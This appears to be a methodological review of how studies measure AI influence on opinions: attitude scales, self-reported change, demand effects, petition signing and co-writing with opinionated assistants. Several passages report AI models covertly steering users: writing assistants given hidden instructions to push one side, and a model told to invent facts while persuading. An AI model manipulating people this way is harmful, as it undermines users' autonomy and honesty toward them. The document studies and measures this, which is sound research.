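# Why different measures of opinion change often disagree in studies of AI influence

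## What AI influence studies measure and how measures can disagree

Research on AI influence examines whether contact with an AI system changes people's opinions or behaviour. Most studies concern large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many are online survey experiments about politics or health. Researchers measure influence by asking people how far they agree with a policy, reading what people write about it, collecting ratings of the AI, or counting signatures and donations. These measures often give different results for how large the influence is and which model or persuasion strategy is most influential.

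### The standard experiment

A computer randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which is exposed to the AI's influence, or a control group, which is not. The influence may be a single persuasive message, a conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, or a writing assistant that repeatedly suggests phrases favourable to one side. Afterwards, both groups answer the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average in politics, age and temperament, so any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment.

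*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The model was instructed to persuade them of a set position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The researchers then compared these participants' final answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

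Asking for participants' opinions beforehand is useful but optional. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier experiment with 25,982 Americans, participants gave their opinion only once. Some had just read a message of 150 to 250 words by a language model, some had read one by human researchers, and the control group had read nothing. The study measured persuasion as the difference between the groups' average opinions.

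Control groups differ from study to study, and an effect is hard to interpret without knowing what the control group did. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, so that talking to a chatbot could not by itself explain the result. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings about AI persuasion, so its control group talked with the persuasive AI but got no warning. This group moved about 8 points in the direction the AI argued for.

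### Effects and their units

An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue, policy or group, such as support for a road toll. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the toll would shorten bus journeys, and surveys usually record it as a degree of confidence. A belief can change without the attitude changing, as when someone comes to believe that the toll would shorten bus journeys but still opposes it because of what it costs.

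The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between people in the treatment group and people in the control group. Suppose that support for the toll, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 50 in the control group and 58 among people who talked with a chatbot. The treatment effect is 8 points. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in five may have moved by 40 points while the rest did not move, so the effect does not show that the chatbot converted 8 people in every 100. It is easy to misread it that way because Hackenburg and many others write "percentage points" for movement along such a scale.

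Percentage points in the ordinary sense describe a difference between two shares. If 30% of the control group and 42% of the treatment group sign a petition for the toll, the effect is 12 percentage points. The same result is a relative increase of 40%, which sounds more impressive.

To compare effects across different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25, the 8-point effect becomes 8 / 25 = 0.32 standard deviation units, which papers also write as *d* or SD. A shift from 4.00 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also 0.32. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. When 30% sign, that is about 0.46, so the 12-point effect on signing is 0.12 / 0.46, or about 0.26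 units. The effect on signing is therefore larger than the effect on attitude in raw points but smaller in standard deviation units. Anyone comparing the sizes of two effects needs to check whether the result depends on the unit.

### Four records of one participant

A hypothetical participant, Ruth, talks with a chatbot that argues for the road toll. Her support rises from 35 to 50. Afterwards, she writes a short essay that repeats the chatbot's argument that tolls speed up buses but ends by opposing the toll. She rates the chatbot's trustworthiness 6 out of 7. Then she declines to sign a petition in favour of the toll.

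Ruth's scale answers are self-reported attitudes and beliefs, the most common type of outcome. They show that she described her view differently after the conversation, but not that the chatbot caused all 15 points of the change. People asked the same question twice often give two different answers, and nobody can observe how Ruth would have answered without the conversation. Researchers therefore estimate effects for groups rather than individuals. Ruth may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect.

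The essay belongs to a second family of measures, what people write, and it gives two conflicting results. Its expressed stance, the side a coder judges it to take, is against the toll. Its argument content, the particular reasons it gives, includes the bus argument from her conversation with the AI. We can't tell from the essay whether she found that argument convincing or used it merely because it was at hand. With a biased writing assistant, this would be even harder to tell, because she might have accepted the sentence about buses just to save typing.

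Her mark for trustworthiness is a rating, as are marks for how convincing a message seemed, which researchers call perceived persuasiveness or perceived message effectiveness. A rating records an impression of the speaker or message, and may not reflect any change of mind. In *Working with AI to Persuade*, an early experiment on vaccine messages, Karinshak and colleagues (2023) showed people short texts labelled as coming from an AI, from doctors or from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Participants rated texts with the AI label as less effective than texts with the CDC label, but their attitudes to vaccination were similar whatever the label.

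Signing the petition is a behavioural outcome, something a participant does. Ruth's refusal shows that she would not act at that moment and on those terms. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, people counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their full name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from a campaign group. Someone who had become more sympathetic to a cause might still not want to join the mailing list. A signature also doesn't prove that someone changed their mind, because they may have agreed all along and only needed to be asked.

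The chatbot had some success with Ruth if we judge by the scale, the bus argument and the trust rating, but none if we judge by her essay's stance and the petition.

### Three kinds of disagreement

When researchers write that two measures disagree, they may mean any of three things.

The measures may differ in the size or sign of the average effect. In the warning experiments, for example, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that the warnings reduced attitude persuasion by 48%. Participants' trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 0–100 scale, too little to distinguish from no change. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the warnings had almost no effect.

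The measures may also differ in which people score higher. The person-level correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when people who score high on one measure also score high on the other. Ruth lowers it because her trust is high but she didn't sign.

Finally, the measures may disagree about which conditions have larger effects. A condition is one version of the treatment, such as one model or one strategy. This is the disagreement that matters to anyone choosing between models, and the condition-level correlation captures it. The disagreement can be severe. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. Most of the tests used another language model as the audience. Seven different models ranked first on at least one test.

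An invented experiment shows how the three measures differ. Three versions of a chatbot, A, B and C, each argue for the toll to 100 people, and another 100 people form the control group. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone ends the study as either a supporter with a score of 75 or a non-supporter with a score of 25.

| Group | Average attitude | Attitude effect (points) | Signatures | Signing effect (percentage points) | Supporters who signed | Non-supporters who signed |
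|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | – | 30 | – | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| A | 58 | 8 | 42 | 12 | 36 of 66 | 6 of 34 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 43 | 13 | 36 of 60 | 7 of 40 |
| C | 52 | 2 | 44 | 14 | 36 of 54 | 8 of 46 |

Both average effects are positive, 5 points on attitude and 13 percentage points on signing, so the measures agree that the chatbot influences people. But they give opposite rankings of its versions. Version A has the largest effect on attitude and the smallest on signing, version C has the reverse, and the condition-level correlation is −1.

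Yet in every group, supporters sign far more often than non-supporters: 55% against 18% in A, 60% against 18% in B, and 67% against 17% in C. The person-level correlation between attitude and signing is 0.35 in A, 0.42 in B and 0.49 in C. These figures alone could make an attitude scale seem a fair substitute for measuring signing.

That conclusion would be wrong for comparing chatbots, because the person-level correlation is 0.44 even in the control group, where there was no persuasion. People who already like a toll are more likely to sign for it. Random assignment gives each condition the same starting mix of people on average, so comparing conditions removes these existing differences and leaves only what each version changed. Version A produced 16 more supporters than the control group had, but it got no more signatures from its 66 supporters than version C got from its 54. A chatbot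 can therefore be good at changing minds but not at getting willing people to sign, or the reverse.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation across conditions between effects on attitudes and effects on petition signing. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who did.

The invented signing effects are one point apart, which is too close to rank reliably with samples of ordinary size. Hackenburg and colleagues planned for 1,000 people per strategy in their second experiment. With that many people in each condition, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference between two signing rates near 43% is about 4 points either way, so chance alone could change the order of A, B and C. A reversed ranking would be credible only if it came from much larger samples or appeared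 again in repeated studies.

### How the choice of outcome enters a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools separate studies into one estimate, which requires deciding which outcome in each study will represent persuasion. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) asked whether LLMs persuade people better than humans do. Their search found 112 distinct records, from which seven studies met the criteria, providing 12 estimates and 17,422 participants. The pooled difference was 0.02 in Hedges' *g*, a standard deviation unit with a correction for small samples, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On average, they found no reliable difference between LLMs and humans, but individual results varied widely.

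The finding is dated because the search stopped in May 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI was more persuasive than human experts, in experiments that pitted it against elite debaters, including four world champions. But the way Hölbling and colleagues handled outcomes is still instructive, because anyone writing a later synthesis faces the same decision.

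They accepted attitude change, policy support, intention to act, compliance and perceived message effectiveness as measures of persuasion. Because these are not equivalent, they took from each study the measure closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour, and used perceived effectiveness only when a study had nothing better. They included only one effect per experiment because several outcomes from the same people are not independent evidence.

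The detailed table in Hölbling and colleagues lists 12 estimates. Eight measure attitude change, policy support or agreement with a claim, two measure perceived effectiveness, one measures intention, and one measures compliance in a quiz. None measures petition signing or donations. The pooled figure of 0.02 therefore mostly reflects answers on opinion scales, and it doesn't show whether people or machines are better at getting others to act politically.

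The rule was also hard to apply consistently. Both perceived-effectiveness estimates come from Karinshak and colleagues, who compared messages by GPT-3, a 2020 model, with messages by the CDC. They also measured attitudes to vaccination, and an attitude seems closer to a change in belief than a judgement that a message "made me stop and think". When the messages had no source label, GPT-3's lead in the published averages was about 0.20 standard deviations on perceived effectiveness, 0.23 on attitude and 0.33 on argument strength, even though the same people read the same texts. Swapping effectiveness for attitude in one of the 12 estimates would barely change the pooled result, but a choice between attitudes and actions could make a much larger difference, as the toll example shows.

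An automated meta-analysis of the same question found a larger effect. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI agents to find studies, extract their results and combine them. The system used 20 estimates from eight studies, sometimes several from one experiment, and produced a pooled effect of 0.14 in favour of LLMs, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. From the vaccine study, it took perceived effectiveness, argument strength and attitude. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.02 and 0.14 mainly to which studies the system found, rather than to the outcomes it included. They also judge that one of the eight studies should have been excluded because it measured which messages people preferred.

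The original 12 estimates also could not show how much the type of outcome matters. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether results varied with the model, the subject and the format of the exchange, but not with the type of outcome. Ten estimates were classed as attitude, one as intention and one as behaviour, so such a test would have had almost no basis for comparison.

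## Self-reported attitude change

In most experiments on AI influence, people rate their agreement with a statement but are not asked whether they changed their minds. Some researchers also ask this, and the two answers often disagree, even though the same person gives both in the same session.

### The Levers experiments

In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked each participant the same three questions about one political issue before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their first answers in a text box. For the first round of conversations, the researchers picked ten issues with moderate public support, because someone who starts at 98 can move up by only two points.

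People who talked with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended 11.8 points closer to the position it argued for than the control group did. The effect was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok-3 and 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers have since released much stronger models. The two versions of GPT-4o differ mainly in their later training, which made a difference of 3.2 points, compared with the 1.6 points that the researchers' fitted trend gives for a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points.

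When the researchers put the same questions to people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. An immediate effect of 8 points would therefore shrink to about 3, which is still a real change for a nine-minute conversation. But a study that measures attitudes only at the end of the chat will report an effect more than twice as large as one that measures them a month later.

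Hackenburg and colleagues also asked why some versions of the AI moved people further. Of the eight strategies they tested, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. They then had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation (its "information density"). Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The condition-level correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect.

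The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. In one experiment, the researchers trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source chatbots, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.3 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points.

The attitude scale also can't show whether people moved for good reasons. A participant who moves 10 points because of a true statistic gets the same score as one who does so because of an invented one. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When a large Llama model was told to make information up, its share of false claims rose but its persuasive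 effect did not.

### Asking twice or only once

The researchers could have asked for attitudes only at the end, as in the earlier single-message experiment. The results would have been noisier, because people differ widely on any policy for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Also asking at the start lets researchers remove much of that variation.

Asking for people's opinions before as well as after the AI interaction can make estimates much more precise. If two groups have *n* people each and answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between the groups in an after-only design is σ√(2/*n*). Adjusting for the first answer multiplies this by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between first and second answers. With σ = 25, *n* = 1,000 and ρ = 0.8, the 95% margin of error falls from about ±2.2 points to ±1.3. An after-only study would need almost 2,800 people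 per group to match that precision. Many of the interesting differences between models and strategies are only 2 or 3 points, so the adjustment often determines whether a study can detect them.

A first answer also let Hackenburg and colleagues look separately at people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Among them, the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training had an effect of 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 points among all participants. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, slightly unevenly across conditions. The researchers used the first answers to rerun their analysis on the assumption that these people's attitudes had not changed, and the main results held.

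Asking people for their opinion before they use the chatbot may affect the answer they give afterward. The first question tells them what the study is about. Some may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the measured effect too small. Others may guess that the researchers are looking for a change and report one, which would make the effect too large. An after-only design, which omits the first question, avoids both problems.

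In 2021, the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared the designs and concluded that these distortions were small enough for researchers to ask twice whenever they could. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports that their paper had 198 citations by January 2025, 88 of which served only to justify asking twice. However, the evidence came from six experiments on convenience samples of practised survey-takers. This limitation matters less for AI persuasion research than for political science in general, because many AI studies recruit from similar online panels. It would matter more in a study of people who rarely answer surveys.

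Asking twice doesn't remove the need for a control group, because answers can drift without any persuasion.

### Asking people whether they changed

A change question asks people directly whether something made them more or less supportive, so researchers seem to need neither an earlier answer nor a control group. Pollsters often use such questions. In 2017, for example, a poll in Alabama asked whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made voters more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely".

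Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that many of those voters really meant that they supported Moore anyway. Psychologists call this response substitution, in which people use a question to express something they want to say instead of answering it. A committed supporter of a road toll who talks with a pro-toll chatbot may report becoming "more supportive" even if their score was 90 both before and after the conversation.

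Graham and Coppock tested this explanation by letting a random subset of people state their current level of support before answering the change question. If people were using the change question to express their level of support, they would then have less need to do so. The share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points overall. According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, it fell by 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and only 2.2 among independents, who had less of a party position to express.

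They also checked the answers against randomised experiments. One concerned a little-known Republican state legislator who denied a Democratic colleague's accusation of sexual harassment. Some participants answered a change question about the accusation. Others took part in an ordinary experiment, where half read about the accusation, half did not, and everyone rated their support for the legislator on a seven-point scale.

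| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support the legislator | 87% | 24% |
| Said it made no difference | 11% | 57% |
| Effect on support in the experiment (scale points) | +0.02 | −2.01 |
| Effect according to the counterfactual format (scale points) | −0.49 | −1.07 |

According to the change question, the accusation reduced support for the Republican legislator mainly among Democrats, but the experiment shows that the loss was among Republicans. Democrats were already unlikely to support a Republican, so they had little support to withdraw.

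The last row of the table uses an alternative that Graham and Coppock propose, the counterfactual format. It first asks for a person's present attitude, *Y*(1), and then asks how they would have answered if they had not known the information. The estimated effect is *Y*(1) − *Ỹ*(0), where *Ỹ*(0) is the person's guess. Ruth, whose support for the toll rose from 35 to 50, would answer 50 and then try to imagine her view without the chatbot. If she guessed 45, her estimated effect would be 5 points, although her original answer of 35 suggests 15. The format depends on her guess, but it separates two judgements that a change question makes her combine.

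Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change question gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons, where guessing would have been wrong in about ten. The counterfactual format was wrong in three. According to the *Errata*, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one was distinguishable from zero in two of those three; the original article had claimed this for all three. The third case is the Democrats in the table, who thought the accusation had lowered their opinion of the legislator by about half a point when the experiment found no drop.

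The comparison makes the counterfactual format look somewhat more accurate than it is, because its estimates reuse the answers from which Graham and Coppock calculated the experimental effects, so chance errors shift both in the same direction. Even so, the two estimates differed significantly in six of the 20 cases. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the format as a measure of what people believe about their own change. In a chatbot experiment, a researcher can record people's opinions before the conversation. The format is more useful when the influence has already happened, for instance with people who have been using a chatbot at home for months.

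### Felt and measured change in AI studies

Three recent studies recorded both people's attitudes and their impressions of the AI's influence. The largest, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. They wanted to know whether such conversations move people in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, discuss it in groups and question experts.

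Opinion changes after the chats partly resembled those in four earlier deliberative polls. Average changes across 65 policy proposals were positively associated with the changes in those polls, while the travel group showed no such association. But opinions spread out slightly after the chats, whereas they had moved closer together in the polls.

After discussing a policy topic with a chatbot, about 44% of participants said it had changed their views. Their answers about individual proposals before and after the discussion differed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about US politics, and 1.30 points for questions about AI chatbots. The measured difference was 38% larger on the chatbot questions, but almost the same share of people reported a change (44.0% and 43.8%).

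Neither figure is a clean measure of influence. Participants answered the felt-change question once for a topic with several proposals, so they could correctly answer yes if they had changed their mind on only one. The measured figures are averages of absolute differences, which count movement in either direction, so random variation alone would make them positive. If each of a person's answers varied randomly around a fixed opinion with a standard deviation of 0.83 points, the average absolute difference between two answers would be about 0.94 without any persuasion. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues base their main conclusions on average changes that take direction into account, and compare them with the travel group. People may also have had less settled views about chatbots than about taxes, which would make their answers vary more.

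*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, shows how large this background movement can be. Its 266 participants either debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o, debated with a version that had their personal details and earlier opinions, or, in the control group, read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. The average absolute change on a five-point scale was 0.75 in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. After adjustment for topic, the changes with the two chatbots were 0.12 and 0.18 points larger than in the control group, and neither difference was statistically significant.

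Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions "barely shifted", but their groups of about 83 people were too small to establish that. In the Levers experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a written message by 2.9 to 3.6 points out of 100, or about 0.12 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. Jiang and colleagues' result is compatible with an advantage of that size, although they measured absolute change, which is not an identical outcome.

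They also report that people cannot accurately perceive a language model's influence, but what they measured was narrower. Participants rated how far apart they and the chatbot had been at the start and how much they agreed at the end. The actual gap narrowed by 1.77 points on a five-point scale, or 44% of its range, mostly because the chatbot's stated position moved towards the participant's. The perceived gap narrowed by 2.32 points on a nine-point scale, or 29% of its range. People seem to have underestimated how far the chatbot came to agree with them, but the ratings do not show whether they noticed changes in their own opinions.

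The third study, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), followed people for longer. Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Of 2,644 people who registered, 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strong their initial arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their views.

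*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that look contradictory. Conviction scores were mostly 90 or above and tended to stay there from week to week, but many of the same participants rated their felt change between 60 and 90. The researchers interpret felt change as a sense of having been influenced, separate from any lasting change of belief. Consistent with this, people who trusted language models more also reported more change. An answer about change may partly express regard for the chatbot, much as voters used the question about Moore to express support.

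Another, simpler possibility is that because the felt-change question didn't specify a direction, someone whose original view had grown stronger could honestly report both high felt change and high conviction. The study can't test this because it had no attitude scale before the chats and no control group. The first conviction score came after the first conversation, when any initial change would already have happened.

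None of the three studies therefore shows whether people can tell that their own opinions have changed. To find out, researchers would need to compare the change each person reports with the change measured in that person, and ask a control group the same questions to see how often people report influence when there was none.

### Demand effects

Part of any effect measured with an attitude scale may be a demand effect, because a person who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for a road toll can easily guess what the experiment is about.

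*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) is the best-known test of whether participants in online surveys give the answers they think researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, at random, what the experiment was meant to show. In one experiment, people read a news article about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, and one version stressed the group's right to free speech. If participants wanted to please researchers, knowing the hypothesis should have made the effects larger. On average, it made no detectable difference. Even when participants were offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, the effects changed in some experiments but not when all five were pooled.

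One objection is that the participants may not have been paying attention, and people who skim past a statement of the hypothesis can't act on it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses this explanation and attributes it to the researcher Gaurav Sood. If inattention explains the result, the result is less reassuring about chatbot studies, where people do pay attention. In the Levers experiments, participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but they continued for seven on average.

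Mummolo and Peterson argue that demand effects in laboratories come largely from subtle cues in personal contact with researchers, and that online surveys have little such contact. A chatbot that replies to everything a participant writes and keeps arguing for the same conclusion restores some of that contact, so it also weakens this protection against demand effects. Their result makes large demand effects in AI studies less likely, but they did not test conversations.

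Researchers can also measure the pressure by creating it on purpose. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) did this with around 19,000 participants in standard economic games. In an invented chatbot experiment, suppose researchers tell some people in each group that they hope for high support for the toll, and others that they hope for low support. Average support is 60 and 55, respectively, after the persuasive chat, and 52 and 49 in the control group. If this pressure is at least as strong as any that participants would normally feel, the true effect lies between 55 − 52 = 3 points and 60 − 49 = 11 points. The range is wide, but it excludes zero. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough and that such bounds work well where doubts remain.

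Two AI studies come close to directly testing whether people mainly want to go along with whatever the chatbot is arguing for, because they told people about the persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 0–100 scale (0.25 standard deviations), while a label saying only that it was an AI made almost no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* also found less persuasion when people were warned first. If people mainly wanted to go along with the chatbot, telling them its aim should have moved them further.

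These results count against the simplest version of the objection, but they don't measure the demand effect. The disclosure also made people see the chatbot as more manipulative and less warm, so resistance to the chatbot could have outweighed a wish to help the researchers. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected the warning to work, and reported less change for that reason.

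A demand effect biases some comparisons more than others. If two versions of a chatbot have true effects τ₁ and τ₂ and the same demand effect *b*, the measured difference between them is (τ₁ + *b*) − (τ₂ + *b*) = τ₁ − τ₂, so the bias cancels and doesn't affect their ranking. The bias remains when either version is compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, because those people had no chatbot to agree with. The estimated average effect is then too large by *b*.

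Demand effects can also distort percentage comparisons. In the Levers experiments, the instruction to use facts had an effect of 10.60 points and the plain instruction had an effect of 8.34, so the facts instruction was 27% more persuasive. If 3 points of each were a demand effect, the true effects would be 7.60 and 5.34. The difference would still be 2.26 points, but the facts instruction would be 42% more persuasive.

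However, the bias may not be constant. A chatbot that recites evidence for one side may make the purpose of the study more obvious than one that tells a story. If the demand effect were 2.3 points larger under the instruction to use facts than under the plain instruction, it would account for the whole advantage of using facts. To rule this out, researchers would have to apply the deliberate pressure used by de Quidt and colleagues in each condition and check that answers shift by the same amount.

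## Stance and arguments in what people write

Researchers can score a written answer for its expressed stance (the side it takes), its argument content (the reasons and topics in it), and its textual similarity (how closely it resembles something the AI wrote).

The similarity between two texts is a poor guide to whether they take the same stance. One common measure of similarity, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If a chatbot writes "tolls make buses faster", the reply "tolls do not make buses faster" scores 0.67 despite contradicting it, because the two sentences share four of their six distinct words. A reply of "road charges speed up public transport" agrees with the chatbot but scores 0 because it has no words in common with the original sentence.

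The stance of a text may not reflect the writer's opinion when an AI helped write it. If an assistant finishes Ruth's sentence with the claim that tolls speed up buses, she may accept it because it saves typing, because she already believed it, or because reading it persuaded her. A coder will label the sentence the same way in all three cases.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Much of the later work on this problem builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-3. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the assistant generated a continuation, which appeared at the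 cursor letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word, ask for another, or keep typing.

The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society for one group of writers, and that it is bad for society for the other group. When the instruction appeared only at the start, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

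A separate group of 500 judges then labelled the sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable or critical assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for their assistant's position. Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) and averaged the scores within each post. Each assistant shifted post scores towards its own position by about 0.29 points, or 0.5 standard deviations.

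Participants then answered a survey that asked whether social media is good for society. The researchers separated this question from the writing task to make its purpose less obvious. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

The effect on writing therefore looks more than twice as large as the effect on attitudes, but part of the gap comes from measuring both in standard deviations. A post's score averages about six sentences, which evens out some of the random variation, while a survey answer is a single choice from three options. When both are scored from −1 to 1, the survey answers have a standard deviation of about 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the posts. On that scale, the survey effects are about 0.18 and 0.16 points, and the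 effect on writing is 0.29 points, which is still about 70% larger.

Only a minority thought the assistant had influenced them. Among people whose own view matched the assistant's, 34% agreed that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who held a different view.

To sort people in this way, Jakesch and colleagues needed to know what participants had thought before the experiment. They asked about this at the end, because asking in advance might have made people feel committed to their first answer. The groups' answers differed by 0.14 standard deviations, although random assignment should have made their earlier opinions alike on average. Some people probably remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. The same error would affect the counterfactual format that Graham and Coppock proposed, in which people estimate what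 they would have thought without the influence.

### How much of the effect was copying

Participants typed 63% of their sentences themselves. They wrote about 25% jointly with the assistant, usually by starting a sentence and letting the assistant finish it, and accepted the other 11.5% whole from the assistant. One in four participants accepted none of the assistant's text, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from it.

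These shares are enough to estimate how much of the written effect could be copied text. The judges also labelled a sample of the suggestions, and 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side, as did 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had begun. If the accepted and jointly written sentences had the same mix of opinions, they would move the average post by roughly 0.20 to 0.25 points, which is most of the measured 0.29. This estimate is probably too high. People accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with the assistant, so some copied sentences replaced similar ones they would have written anyway.

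Copying may reflect agreement or convenience, especially among paid participants who want to finish quickly. To check for convenience, Jakesch and colleagues compared people by how long they spent writing. The effect on posts was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 points among those who took four to six minutes. They concluded that convenience added to the effect but could not explain all of it, because the assistant influenced even people who took five minutes, ample time to write the five required sentences.

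That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is weaker than the main experiment because nobody assigned people to write quickly or slowly. Accepting suggestions saves time, so fast writing is partly a result of copying. People who took longer may also have already had firmer opinions. A better test would make accepting a suggestion slower for a random subset of participants, so that copying no longer saved them time.

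The survey offered no suggestions to accept, so copying could not have directly produced the effect there. Something about the writing session had changed how people answered a separate question. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant mainly persuaded people with arguments, because its effect on what participants wrote was present from the first sentence and did not grow. But copying suggestions would also produce a steady effect from the start, so this pattern is weak evidence about how attitudes changed.

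### Attitude change without accepted suggestions

A larger follow-up tested whether the attitude effect depends on copying. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reported two experiments with 2,582 participants, and *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. All then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics.

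On a five-point scale, people who used the biased assistant ended nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. Their attitudes also moved further than those of people who had read the list. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words.

People who refuse every suggestion are not a random sample, so comparing them with the whole control group could mislead. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so opponents of testing should be overrepresented among the refusers in a pro-testing group. This most obvious bias should make the refusers less favourable to testing than the control group, yet they ended up more favourable. Reading the suggestions was probably enough to make some of them more favourable.

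The comparison with the list is harder to interpret. A later version of the abstract, titled *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributes part of the assistant's influence to people including biased viewpoints in their own text. But people read the list once, before writing, while the assistant kept offering arguments as they wrote and fitted each one to the current sentence. Repetition, timing or relevance could explain why the assistant had more influence than the list, even if the act of writing contributed nothing.

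The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, which avoids the problems of commitment and faulty memory. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The treatment group's attitudes moved from their earlier level towards the assistant's position, and the control group's did not.

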